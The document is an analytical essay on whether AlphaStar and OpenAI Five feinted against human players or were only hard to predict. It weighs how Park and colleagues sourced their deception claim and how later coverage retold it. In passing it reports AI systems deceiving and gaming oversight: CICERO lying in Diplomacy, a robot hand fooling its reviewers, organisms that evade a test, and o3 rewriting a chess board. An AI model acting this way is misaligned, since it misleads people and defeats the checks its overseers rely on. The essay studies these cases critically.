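# Feints and misdirection by AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

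## The two games, what players cannot see, and how the agents were trained

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five are programs that learned to play video games well enough to beat strong professionals. DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, built AlphaStar for StarCraft II, a war game between two players. OpenAI built OpenAI Five for Dota 2, in which two teams of five fight over a map. OpenAI Five finished its training in April 2019, and DeepMind published its account of the finished AlphaStar that October.

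AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, still come up in writing on AI deception. Both games hide most of the map from each side, which makes it possible to mislead an opponent. Several writers cite AlphaStar as a system that learned to feint, meaning to threaten one place and attack another. A more sceptical reading is that the agents were only hard to predict. Choosing between these views requires some knowledge of the games and of how the agents were trained.

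### What happens in a game

Competitive StarCraft II is usually played one against one. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which differ in their units and buildings, and starts with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather resources, which the player uses to produce more workers, buildings, soldiers and aircraft, and to research better ones. Players soon set up more bases elsewhere on the map, so they have more than one place to defend. A player who loses every building loses the game. A game lasts around ten minutes on average and involves thousands of orders.

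Players have to guess what their opponent is doing when they decide what to buy. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the post that announced the system that January, compares the game to rock-paper-scissors because no single strategy is best. For example, an army of any size loses to aircraft if it cannot shoot upwards. Players therefore send a worker or another cheap unit to scout the enemy's base, and infer the enemy's plan from the buildings there.

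In Dota 2, each of the ten players controls one hero, a character with its own abilities, rather than building an army. The two teams of five have bases in opposite corners of a square map, connected by three paths called lanes. Weak computer-controlled soldiers called creeps constantly walk down the lanes, and defensive towers stand along the way. Heroes earn gold from creeps, towers and fallen enemies and spend it on items that make them stronger. The team that destroys the main building in the enemy base wins, typically after about 45 minutes. Five heroes cannot cover the whole map, so a great deal depends on guessing where the other five are. If three of them disappear from their lanes, they may be gathering to attack a tower or closing in on a hero who has strayed too far forward. Heroes can also teleport across the map to help defend a threatened spot, but this leaves another spot undefended.

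In both games, a fog of war hides the parts of the map that are not near a player's own units and buildings. Teammates in Dota 2 share what they see. In StarCraft II, the map keeps showing an enemy building as a scout last saw it, which can be out of date. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) write in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the technical paper on OpenAI Five, that strong play under these conditions requires making inferences from incomplete data and modeling what the opponent is likely to do.

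### Feints and what resembles them

A *feint* is a visible move that suggests an attack in one place, so that the opponent defends there while the real effort goes elsewhere. For example, a StarCraft player might march a dozen soldiers up to the enemy's main base in plain view. While the enemy brings its army home to meet them, transport ships unload the real attacking force at a second, unguarded base. An attack that turns back because the defenders arrived in time is not a feint, even though it looks the same on screen at first.

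*Misdirection* is the wider term and covers any behaviour that makes an opponent more confident of something false. For example, a player might start building an aircraft factory while the enemy's scout is watching, then cancel it once the scout has gone, so that the enemy wastes money on anti-aircraft defences. This is misdirection but not a feint, because it doesn't suggest an attack at any particular place.

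*Concealment* means keeping units or plans out of sight without suggesting anything false. For example, three Dota heroes conceal themselves when they wait in the fog beside a lane and do nothing to suggest they are elsewhere.

*Unpredictability* is play that leaves an opponent unsure what comes next without pointing them to a wrong answer. Suppose a StarCraft player tosses a coin before each game, attacks early on heads and builds up an economy on tails. Game theorists call a rule that chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities a *mixed strategy*. An opponent who knows about the coin can correctly put the chance of an early attack at 50 per cent and still prepare for the wrong thing half the time. A successful feint does point the opponent to a wrong answer. Someone who thought an attack equally likely in the north and south sees soldiers in the north, now thinks the north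 nine times as likely as the south, and loses the south.

The cases therefore differ in whether the opponent's belief changed. Both games save *replays*, files that record every action of a game and let anyone watch it again from either side's view. A replay doesn't show what the defender believed, so that has to be inferred from what it does show: what the defender could see and where the defender's units went.

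### How AlphaStar learned

Each program chooses its actions using a *policy*, a learned mapping from what it has observed so far to the probabilities of its next actions. During a match, the program draws each action from those probabilities, so every choice is slightly random.

DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate human players. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Nature*, October 2019) describes how the team used 971,000 replays of games by players in the top 22 per cent to train the policy to predict each next action the human took. They then refined it on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. Imitation alone produced a program that ranked above 84 per cent of human players.

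Reinforcement learning came next. The program plays and receives a reward, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to good results more likely. AlphaStar's main reward was the outcome of the game, +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training also used human data. It penalized the agents whenever their action probabilities drifted from those of the imitation policy, and some of the time it gave them extra reward for following an opening from a human game (the first 20 units and buildings, in order). In a smaller experiment, Vinyals and colleagues measured a strength of 1,540 on a chess-style rating scale with all these uses of human data, and 149 without any human data.

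The remaining problem was choosing opponents. In *self-play*, an agent improves by playing against current and past versions of itself. It learns quickly but can cycle through strategies without improving overall, because strategy A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A. DeepMind addressed this with a *league*, a population of agents that trained by playing one another. The main agents tried to beat every opponent. "Main exploiters" played only against the main agents to find their weaknesses, while "league exploiters" looked for strategies that no agent in the population could handle. DeepMind trained twelve agents this way for 44 days and saved almost 900 frozen copies of them as additional opponents.

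Main agents played about half their games against past players, and the matchmaking favoured the ones they found hardest to beat. If P is the agent's chance of beating a past player, it met that player with a probability proportional to (1 − P)^p, where p is a positive constant that controls how strong this preference is. With p = 2, for example, a player the agent beats nine times in ten gets a weight of 0.01, one it beats three times in ten gets 0.49, and one it always beats gets zero. A main agent would therefore repeatedly face any trick that reliably worked against it, whether a feint or a fast attack.

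The agents that played professionals in December 2018 came from an earlier, looser league that ran for 14 days. According to DeepMind, each agent had its own learning objective. One might have to beat a single rival, while another might have to beat a range of rivals and build more of a certain unit. Agents played up to 200 years of game time.

The human replays complicate any claim about feints. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) mentions in passing that StarCraft players devise ploys to deceive each other, and a collection of nearly a million of their games very probably contains many feints. If AlphaStar feinted, it may have learned the outward form of the manoeuvre by imitation, before it had played any games of its own.

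### How OpenAI Five learned

OpenAI Five started from random parameters and learned by self-play, with 80 per cent of its games against its latest version and 20 per cent against older ones. OpenAI (2018) reported that the heroes wandered aimlessly about the map in the first games. After several hours of training they began to keep to lanes and collect gold, and after several days they were using basic human strategies. The run that produced the final program lasted from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019, with interruptions.

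Human judgement shaped the reward. A win was worth 5 points, but waiting 45 minutes for the result makes learning slow, so OpenAI added points for things players generally consider good. Destroying a tower earned between 2.25 and 4.5 points, depending on the tower, and a hero lost 1 point for dying. The program then subtracted the enemy team's average reward, so that one side could gain only at the other's expense. Five copies of the same network controlled the five heroes. Early in training, each copy learned mostly from its own hero's points. By the end, all five learned from the team's average, which reduced the penalty to a hero for sacrificing itself to help the other four.

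Hand-written scripts bought OpenAI Five's items. Training randomly varied these purchases using statistics from human games, which Berner and colleagues say was the system's only use of human game data. OpenAI Five would therefore have to learn any feint through its own play, which makes the system a clearer test than AlphaStar of whether self-play can discover one.

OpenAI Five also played a reduced version of Dota 2. It supported 17 of the 117 heroes available at the time, and OpenAI removed several items that let a player control more than one unit, because supporting them meant extra engineering work. Two of the removed items, the Illusion Rune and Manta Style, create false copies of a hero, so neither OpenAI Five nor its opponents could use these ready-made decoys.

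### What the agents could see

Both programs received the state of the game as data rather than as an image of the screen. The data included the position, health and other properties of the units each program was allowed to see. OpenAI Five received about 16,000 values at every step. These covered nearly everything a human player could find out, but OpenAI Five got them all at once, while a human has to click around for them. When an enemy hero walked into the fog, OpenAI Five kept receiving the last observation of that hero and the time since it was made.

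AlphaStar played its December 2018 matches through what DeepMind calls the *raw interface*. Human players watch StarCraft II through a camera that shows one part of the map at a time, and they have to keep moving it. The raw interface removed the camera, so AlphaStar received data on every visible unit on the map at once. The fog of war still applied, so enemy units out of sight of AlphaStar's own units and buildings did not appear in its data. Korzekwa, who examined the matches for the research group AI Impacts, notes that fog hid much of the map most of the time.

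Because AlphaStar had no camera to move, it did not have to decide where to look when fighting at two ends of the map, as a human player does. Korzekwa judged that it used this freedom to great effect against MaNa, one of its two professional opponents. But a double attack is not necessarily a feint, since it can succeed against a defender who understands what is happening but cannot attend to both places at once.

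The version in *Nature* had a camera again and was capped at 22 actions in any five seconds. Fog still hid enemy units from it. The one exception was the value function, which received both players' observations. This component was used only in training, where it estimated how the game would end and so helped determine which actions to reinforce.

### Versions and matches

The dates matter because people often say "AlphaStar" or "OpenAI Five" without saying which version they mean.

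| Date | Program | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | OpenAI's one-against-one Dota 2 bot | Top professionals, at The International (the annual world championship) | Bot won |
| 5 August 2018 | OpenAI Five, "benchmark" match | A team of Dota 2 commentators | Won 2–1 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | OpenAI Five, at The International | paiN Gaming; a team listed as "Chinese Legends" | Lost both games |
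| 12 December 2018 | AlphaStar, raw interface | Dario "TLO" Wünsch | Won 5–0 |
| 19 December 2018 | AlphaStar, raw interface, after more training | Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz | Won 5–0 |
| 24 January 2019 | AlphaStar, prototype with camera | MaNa, live | Lost |
| 13 April 2019 | OpenAI Five | OG, the reigning world champions | Won 2–0 |
| 18–21 April 2019 | OpenAI Five, open to the public | 3,193 teams | Won 99.4% of 7,257 games |
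| From July 2019; *Nature* paper in October | AlphaStar, final design, all three races | Anonymous games on the official server | Above 99.8% of ranked players |

Engadget's *DeepMind AI AlphaStar goes 10-1 against top 'StarCraft II' pros* (2019) combines results from two different set-ups in its title. The ten wins came in secret test matches with the raw interface, and DeepMind announced them only on the day of the live game. In his matches, TLO played Protoss, which is not the race he plays professionally. The agent that lost had to manage a camera and had trained for only seven days.

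A different agent won each of the ten games. DeepMind drew these agents, and an eleventh for the live game, from what it calls the Nash distribution, the mixture of league members that is hardest to exploit. The StarCraft site TL.net reported in *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* that one agent massed Disruptors, a unit with a slow and devastating area attack, while others relied on Stalkers that jump short distances. Engadget described AlphaStar's strategies against TLO as completely different each time.

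A professional who loses the first game of a series normally learns something about the opponent and uses it in the second. But here the second opponent was a different policy with different habits. DeepMind was in effect playing a mixed strategy over whole agents, which would have made the series unpredictable even if each agent had played straightforwardly.

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the 30 October post presenting the *Nature* version, describes a final design that instead used a single network for each race, capable of carrying out many strategies. Its opponents on the official server had agreed to take part in the experiment but did not know which of their games were against a machine. They had learned how to interpret visible troop movements mostly from playing people.

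## The view that AlphaStar learned to deceive, and where the claim comes from

The clearest statement of the view that AlphaStar deceived its opponents is in *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), written by five researchers, four of them at the Center for AI Safety. They list more than a dozen AI systems that they judge to have learned to deceive, and they devote five sentences to AlphaStar. They write that it learned to exploit the fog of war, and in particular to feint, which they describe as moving troops somewhere to draw the opponent's attention, "even when it has no intention of launching an attack there". Elsewhere, they describe the same behaviour as pretending to move troops in one direction while secretly planning a different attack.

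### Why a feint would be no surprise

Park and colleagues expect deception to emerge when developers train a program to win games that have a social element or otherwise involve game theory. StarCraft II fits that description. A defender who is wrong about where the attack will come is easier to beat, so habits that cause this mistake should win more games. Training makes winning habits more common, so feints can emerge without developers asking for them.

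Those who say AlphaStar learned to deceive also have a better-documented example from 2017, when a team at Meta trained a program to bargain with people over a set of items. The program learned to show interest in items it had no use for, so that it could later pretend to concede them. The Meta team itself wrote that its agents had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design". A feint is similar in that the attacker shows interest in a place it does not need, and the defender diverts forces to protect it.

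Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others in order to achieve something other than telling the truth. They accept that it is hard to say whether AI systems literally have beliefs and desires, so their definition does not require them. It can therefore apply to a neural network even if the network has no intentions and so cannot intend to mislead anyone. They reason that anyone who wants to reduce the risk needs to know whether a system regularly behaves in ways that people would call deceptive in a human, because the risk from such behavior remains however deception is defined.

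Another example from Park and colleagues shows why this position is reasonable. Researchers at OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, rewarding it when human reviewers approved. The reviewers saw the scene from a single camera angle, and the program learned to get their approval by holding the hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp. Park and colleagues point out that the program had no explicit awareness of the reviewers. The reviewers still wrongly believed that the hand had grasped the ball, and anyone who relied on their approval would have got a robot that could not pick things up.

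Park, Goldstein and colleagues' *AI Deception*, published in revised form in *Patterns* in May 2024, gives a fuller account of an even simpler case. Charles Ofria, who studies digital organisms (small programs that copy themselves and mutate), wanted to stop his organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested them and removed the mutants that did. Copying rates rose anyway, because the surviving organisms had evolved to recognise the test and stop copying while it ran. Few people would say the organisms intended to fool Ofria, but his test had stopped working. He eventually solved the problem by comparing each organism's copying rate with its ancestor's, which did not depend on what the organisms intended.

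The same reasoning applies to a StarCraft player who moves an army to the wrong base. The player loses the other base whether or not anything inside AlphaStar amounted to an intention. If AlphaStar regularly misled people this way, its visible movements were a poor guide to what it would do next, and this worked to its advantage. Park and colleagues worry about the same pattern in more consequential systems.

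The argument does depend on a pattern, though, because a single successful diversion could be luck. In *Patterns*, Park and colleagues concede that the word "systematic" in their definition is subjective, and they treat the definition as a guide rather than a strict test. Even so, having set intention aside, they need some evidence that AlphaStar misled its opponents more than once or twice.

### The article behind the "game data"

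Park and colleagues cite AlphaStar's "game data" as evidence. Their reference for this is a news article, Kelsey Piper's "StarCraft is a deep, complicated war strategy game. Google's AlphaStar AI crushed it", which Vox published on 24 January 2019, the day DeepMind announced AlphaStar. Most readers would take "game data" to mean replays or statistics compiled from them.

Park and colleagues do not quote the article, name a match or a moment in one, say how many feints there were, or explain how anyone distinguished a feint from an attack that AlphaStar abandoned. The blogger pbokelly (2019), in *StarCraft is a deep, complicated war strategy game*, copied out Piper's opening paragraphs the next day. In them, Piper writes that AlphaStar won all but one of its games and that StarCraft players must plan far ahead with imperfect information, but does not mention feints. Even if a news article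 described a feint in detail, a reader would still need the replay to check what the defender could see and where the defender's army went.

The date also limits what Piper could have been writing about. DeepMind had used a different agent in each of the eleven games it had announced by then, so the public had seen each agent play a professional only once. A feint in one game would be evidence about the agent that played it, and perhaps about habits the agents shared from training, but it would not be enough to show a regular pattern in "AlphaStar".

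Park and colleagues give stronger evidence for other cases in the same survey. Their main example is CICERO, a program that Meta built for the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate by message before they move. They read the transcripts of CICERO's games and cite one game by its number. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to move against England and then assured England of its support. The order of the messages rules out the explanation that CICERO made a promise in good faith and later changed course. For Pluribus, a poker program from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, they cite a video of a game in which it bet heavily without the best cards and the other players folded, so anyone can compare the bet with the cards.

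AlphaStar did not send messages, as CICERO did, or hold cards, as Pluribus did. If its soldiers marched north and it then attacked in the south, the moves alone would not show that the south was the target all along. The claim about AlphaStar is therefore harder to establish than the claims about CICERO and Pluribus, and Park and colleagues give much less evidence for it. Their general conclusion would largely hold without AlphaStar, but their good evidence that CICERO lied does not support the claim that AlphaStar feinted.

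The key sentence changed between the preprint and the journal version, which drops the phrase about having no intention. In *Patterns*, AlphaStar sends forces to an area as a distraction, "then launch[es] an attack elsewhere after its opponent had relocated". The new wording is better in one respect, because it describes troop movements and an attack that a replay would record. It also suits a definition of deception that doesn't require intention.

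However, Park and colleagues claim more in the new sentence than in the old one. The preprint called AlphaStar's feints effective without describing how anyone responded to them, whereas in the journal version opponents move their forces and AlphaStar then attacks. A change like that would normally come with a new source, but the reference is still Piper's article. The sequence is also ambiguous, because a player who attacks in earnest, runs into the defending army and redirects the troops to the base that army has just left will produce the same three events. Only the words "as a distraction" exclude this possibility, and they are an interpretation of the moves.

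### The 99.8 per cent of players

In the last of their five sentences, Park and colleagues write that these deceptive capabilities helped AlphaStar defeat 99.8 per cent of active human players. They cite the *Nature* paper by Vinyals and colleagues for the percentage. The sentence is almost the same in the preprint and in *Patterns*, and it combines two different programs.

Piper wrote in January 2019 about the agents that had played TLO and MaNa. The agents in DeepMind's *Nature* paper, published nine months later on 30 October, came from a new league and played under different conditions. DeepLearning.AI's *Take That, Humans* describes the changes as a revamp to put the program on an equal footing with people. The new agents may also have feinted, but an article from January could not have reported it, so that claim would need separate evidence.

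*Take That, Humans* also describes the earlier version as able to see the entire field of play, which could mislead a reader thinking about feints. The description is true only in that the earlier version had no camera to move. The fog still applied to both sides, so either could be wrong about where the other's army was.

AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of ranked players on the official server, which does not mean it defeated them. Scientific American reported that it won 61 of its 90 games against high-ranking players, or about 68 per cent. A player who beat 99.8 per cent of opponents would fail to win about one game in 500, but AlphaStar failed to win 29 of these 90. Wells made the same mistake before the survey did, writing in the Inverse article *DeepMind, A.I. firm behind AlphaGo, has just conquered another classic game*, published in the week of the *Nature* paper, that AlphaStar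 beat 99.8 per cent of the human opponents it faced.

AlphaStar's high ranking shows that it was good at StarCraft II, but not that feints "helped", since it could have earned that ranking through a stronger economy or better control of its units in battle. To show that feints contributed, someone would need to find games decided by a feint, or compare AlphaStar's results with those of a similar agent that did not feint, and Park and colleagues do neither.

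### How the claim changed in retelling

Journalists took up the survey when *Patterns* published it. In Live Science's *'Master of deception'* (2024), Nicholas Fearn wrote that AlphaStar tricked its human opponents by faking troop movements and planning different attacks in secret. This is close to the preprint's shorter description, which includes the secret planning, but it omits the mention of game data and gives no other sign of where the information came from. Fearn also describes the deception as something AlphaStar did to people in general, whereas Park and colleagues presented it as something AlphaStar had learned to do.

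The wording also misdescribes how a feint works. The troops really do move, and the defender draws a false conclusion from their movements. No replay could reveal the secret planning. AlphaStar's policy chose one action after another, and only a study of the network itself could show whether anything in it represented a future attack.

The headline took its phrase from a remark by Park about CICERO. The line beneath it attributes the deception in games to large language models, the type of program behind chatbots, and warns that such skills could spill over into other areas. AlphaStar is not a language model. It could only give orders to units in StarCraft II, so it could not use a trick anywhere else. David Silver, a DeepMind researcher on the project, told Fortune in *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game Starcraft 2* (2019) that the game was too far removed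 from real fighting for AlphaStar to have any immediate, direct military use. The lesson that might carry over to other systems is that rewarding a program for winning can teach it to mislead.

Later in the Live Science article, Fearn obscures that lesson by quoting Simon Bain, chief executive of a data-analytics company, who thinks AI systems deceive because their developers design and train them to. Bain is talking about commercial products, such as systems that steer users towards paid content. Park and colleagues made nearly the opposite point about game-playing programs, whose developers had rewarded success and, in CICERO's case, tried to make the program honest.

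By November 2025 the troop movements had turned into false positions. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, a long survey led from Peking University, describe AlphaStar as having manipulated the fog-of-war system to show false troop positions. Taken literally, this would be a much stranger achievement than a feint, and closer to hacking the game. A player can move units in or out of the enemy's sight, but cannot make the fog display an army where there isn't one. When soldiers walk out of sight, they simply disappear from the enemy's map. (Protoss players can create illusory copies of units, but that is an ordinary ability of one race and has nothing to do with the fog.)

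Chen and colleagues probably meant an ordinary feint, and they could have described one accurately using their own definition of deception. They call a signal deceptive when it leads the receiver to a false belief, the receiver acts sensibly on that belief, and the sender benefits or could benefit. Real soldiers in plain view outside a base the attacker doesn't plan to attack can be such a signal, even though the defender's screen shows every position correctly.

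## The view that the agents were only unpredictable

On the sceptical view, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five mostly beat people by being unpredictable. A StarCraft player can lose a base without believing anything false about where the attack would come, and if the human players could not tell what the programs would do next, the programs had no need to mislead them. There are good reasons to take this view, since the players had little chance to study their opponents and people who watch such games readily see a plan behind an odd move.

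### Too few games to learn from

Professionals predict one another partly from memory. They study a rival's past games before a match and adjust during the match. A player who has just lost to an early attack will probably be cautious in the next game, so the rival may build up an economy instead of attacking early again.

In the discussion under *AI Hasn't Really Mastered StarCraft II*, the blogger Shamus (2019) gave the example of an opponent who only ever attacks from the left. A human who noticed this could normally exploit it in the next game. TLO and MaNa could not do this because they faced a new agent in every game.

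Some of his readers disagreed. One pointed out that professionals bring five or more prepared openings to a tournament and vary them, and that the agents learned nothing between games either. Another answered that a human who varies openings still has a record of favourite plans and signature moves that an opponent can look up. These matches were unusual because the professionals had never seen a game by AlphaStar, which had trained on a large collection of human games.

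According to a third reader, nobody had told TLO about the change of agents, and he planned for a long second game because of a surprise attack in the first. If that is right, TLO had a false belief about his opponent, but it came from the way DeepMind set up the match, not from anything either agent did.

People had slightly more chance to get used to OpenAI Five. OG played it twice, and teams in the public games, which all took place within four days, played a little over two games each on average.

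An unfamiliar style also makes scouting less useful, because what an agent builds may not indicate the same plan as it would for a human. AlphaStar's agents built more workers than professionals normally do. A human who builds that many workers usually plans to fight later, so a professional might relax and then lose to an early attack.

Strictly speaking, this would be misdirection. But the agent would have built them whether or not a scout was watching, and the professional would probably stop making the mistake after a few more games. The sceptic can therefore admit that some players held false beliefs, but argue that these were accidental and would not have lasted.

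### How randomness alone can win

A mixed strategy is sometimes the best way to play. Hespanha shows this in *Application and Value of Deception* with a simplified air raid. An attacker chooses one of two equally valuable targets, A or B, and a defender divides three units between them. Neither sees the other's choice. The defender scores 0 if no unit guards the attacked target, 1 if all three do, and a value in between if one or two do.

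If the attacker always chose A, a defender who worked this out would put all three units there and score 1. Always choosing B fails for the same reason. The attacker's only safe strategy is to pick each target half of the time. The defender also has to choose at random which target gets most of the units. If one unit at the target is worth 0.2 and two are worth 0.6, a defender who keeps all three together scores 0.5 on average, while one who splits them two and one scores 0.4. Game theorists call this pair of strategies an *equilibrium*, because neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

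This attacker is as hard to predict as possible, yet Hespanha notes that deception cannot occur in this version of the game, because both players choose without any information. The defender correctly believes that the two targets are equally likely to be attacked, and still leaves the attacked one unguarded half of the time. A professional who lost to AlphaStar in this way would not have held a false belief.

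But StarCraft players do see things before they decide, and AlphaStar's supporters and critics disagree about what those sightings did to their beliefs.

### What a sighting does to a belief

Misdirection leads a defender to believe something false, whereas unpredictability only leaves the defender unsure. The Allied invasion of France in 1944 is a clear example of misdirection, and *Feints* (Hendricks and McAfee, 2006) uses it to introduce an economic model. The Allies invented an army group near Dover, with inflatable tanks and plywood aircraft, to suggest a landing at Calais. When the real landings came in Normandy, the German high command was convinced that the main attack would come at Calais, so it took them for a diversion and kept 19 divisions at Calais.

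Most cases are less clear, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose an attacker's main army is near base A in 60 per cent of games and near base B in the other 40 per cent. When it is near A, the defender always sees soldiers there. When it is near B, the defender does not see it, but with probability *f* the attacker shows a small detachment at A, which the defender cannot tell from the front of the main army.

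Soldiers therefore appear at A in a share 0.6 + 0.4*f* of all games, and they belong to the main army in a share 0.6. So after a sighting at A, the chance that the main army is there is

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4*f*).

| Value of *f* | Sightings at A in 100 games | Sightings of the main army | Chance that the army is at A after a sighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 60 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 0.6 |

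With *f* = 0, the attacker never uses a decoy, and the defender can trust every sighting. With *f* = 1, soldiers appear at A in every game, so the defender learns nothing from seeing them, and the chance that the army is at A stays at 0.6 after the sighting. Against a defender who knows that *f* = 1, using a decoy in every game has the same effect as hiding the army completely.

Hespanha finds the same effect in a second version of the air raid, in which the defender may reveal one unit before the attacker chooses. In one equilibrium, the defender puts two units at one target and one at the other, then reveals a unit at the stronger target half of the time and at the weaker one the other half. An attacker who sees a unit at A therefore can't tell whether A is the stronger target and might as well choose at random. Hespanha calls it deception when the defender reveals a unit at the weaker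 target, even though this doesn't change a well-informed attacker's belief about which target is stronger.

In the middle case, *f* = 0.5, the attacker misleads a defender who knows *f* in some games without making the defender's beliefs wrong on average. In 20 games out of 100, the army is at B and the detachment is at A. Each of these games involves misdirection, because the defender's belief that the army is at A rises from 0.6 to 0.75 when the army is at B. In another 20 games, the defender sees nothing at A and correctly concludes that the army is at B. Over all the games, the defender's average belief that the army is at A is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6, which is how often it is there.

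A defender might instead assume that *f* = 0, perhaps because human opponents rarely send decoys. This defender is certain after every sighting that the army is at A, and is wrong in 20 of the 80. The defender's average belief that the army is at A is now 0.8, although it is there in only 60 per cent of games. The attacker is behaving as before, but this defender's beliefs are biased towards A.

The two defenders may still lose the same games. If each can guard only one base, both will guard A after a sighting and B otherwise, and both will choose correctly in 80 games out of 100. They behave differently only if they can divide their forces. Someone who is 75 per cent sure of an attack at A may leave some soldiers at B, while someone who is certain may leave B empty. The number of soldiers a player left at the other base is therefore better evidence of the player's beliefs than the result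 of the game.

### What the opponent expects

Whether an agent's opponents have systematically false beliefs thus depends partly on the opponents. By Park and colleagues' definition, the same troop movements could count as deception against a professional who had only played humans, but not against one who had played the agent a hundred times.

*Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) gives a general account of this difference by extending the usual model to include both fully rational players and players who do not reason all the way through the game. In many cases, the rational players exploit the others by misrepresenting their intentions, but are not fooled themselves. A professional facing AlphaStar was also exploitable, but their mistake was more reasonable, because they could have learned to assume that *f* is close to 0 from thousands of games in which that was about right.

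The players who faced the later AlphaStar, which played anonymously on the official server, had even less reason to change their assumptions. If it used decoys more often than people do, or if its soldiers merely wandered about more, they would still have interpreted its moves as they would a person's. In the calculation, *f* is only a frequency, so the defender's belief is the same whether the detachment went to A to draw the defenders or for no reason.

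Aimless movement can cause the same false belief as a feint, which helps the sceptic's case. But this also means the sceptic cannot treat an opponent's consistent mistakes as mere uncertainty. A defender who is sure the army is at A when it is at B is mistaken, unlike Hespanha's first defender, who correctly thought the two targets equally likely.

The fact that AlphaStar chose its actions partly at random does not count against feints, because an attacker may need randomness to feint well. In Hendricks and McAfee's model, an attacker divides forces between two places, and a defender gets an imperfect signal of which place is receiving more. If the signal is fairly reliable, the attacker cannot make a large feint every time, because a defender who knew this would prepare for the opposite of what the signal indicated. Sending everything to the real target every time also fails, because the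 defender would meet it there. The attacker does best by choosing between the two at random, and sends more than half of the forces to the diversion when feinting. If the signal is poor, the attacker can instead make a small feint every time.

The feints can work even though the defender knows the strategy. Hendricks and McAfee show that the defender should still send more forces to the place the signal indicates, because the signal is right often enough. Hespanha finds a similar result for the air raid. If the attacker's reconnaissance is at least as likely to spot two hidden units as one on open display, the attacker should take sightings at face value, even when the defender always puts the displayed unit at the weaker target.

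A player who feints well must also be unpredictable, so the difficulty of anticipating AlphaStar's attacks did not rule out feints. Seeing one misplaced army was not enough to establish that a feint had taken place.

### Finding purpose in odd moves

The other part of the sceptical case is that observers may see a purpose in moves that had none. Human players usually have a reason for an unusual move, and commentators are good at working it out. One reader of Shamus complained that commentators on YouTube tended to "assign human intentions" to AlphaStar too, and to assume that every strange move had an objective, when some of the behaviour could have survived self-play without serving any purpose.

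Another reader replied that every strange move was aimed at victory. The training as a whole was aimed at victory, but that doesn't mean each move was. A policy that won for other reasons could still include pointless marches that did little harm, or habits left over from imitating humans.

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and ten colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute apply a broader version of this complaint to research on whether language models "scheme". A model schemes if it covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

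A chimpanzee called Washoe, who had learned over a hundred signs, signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. She seemed to be combining two words to describe something new. But the researchers had not worked out how often a chimpanzee who signed all day would produce an apt pair by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs repeating a request for an orange.

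Summerfield and colleagues see a similar reliance on good stories in the research on scheming. They also describe a chess study that raises a problem much like the one with feints. Researchers had language models play against Stockfish, a strong chess program, and counted how often the models hacked the game. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of its games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that as evidence of cheating. But the chess researchers also counted unexpected moves as hacks, on the grounds that the model "may be trying to confuse the engine", although it may simply have played a bad move.

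An army that marches towards one base and then attacks another raises the same difficulty. Suppose an agent's army approaches a base and turns back ten times in a typical game, and half of the time its next attack happens to be somewhere else. A viewer could then count five apparent feints per game even if the agent never feinted. Before treating them as evidence of feinting, the viewer would need to know how many to expect by chance.

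Summerfield and colleagues also warn against describing programs as if they had human beliefs and desires. They hold that an agent deceives only if it gives another agent false information while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts. A feint misleads the defender about where the attack will come. AlphaStar had accurate data on where its own army was, but it could have had that data without representing any future attack.

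Reviewers of the newer evidence on language models partly agree with the complaint about anecdotes. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) grants that some experiments produced anecdotes rather than testing a hypothesis, but still treats the behaviour as a real concern. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) covers seven evaluations of strategic deception. Most support the claim, but none earned the top rating, and the paper calls the evidence overall "broad but uniformly weak".

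Even if the warning about human intentions is correct, the defender still had a false belief. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then goes out to play. The owner is wrong about why the dog wants to go out, even if the dog has simply learned that whining gets it into the garden and has no idea what its owner thinks. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it is probably acting out of habit.

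### A pattern that pays

Anyone who thinks that AlphaStar feinted can answer the charge of over-interpretation by showing that the supposed feints reliably helped it win. Summerfield and colleagues themselves illustrate the difference between a pattern and an accident with a tennis player who calls a serve out when it was in. One such call may be a mistake. To tell whether the player is cheating, one has to check whether the bad calls continue and whom they favour, because honest mistakes about an opponent's serve should go both ways.

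Noise in an agent's movements should likewise help the agent about as often as it hurts it. In the calculation above, the army was at B in 40 games, and in half of those there was a detachment at A. Suppose the attacker won 16 of the 20 games with a detachment and 10 of the 20 without one. If the detachment made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur about one time in twenty. If the attacker instead won 160 of 200 games with a detachment and 100 of 200 without one, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

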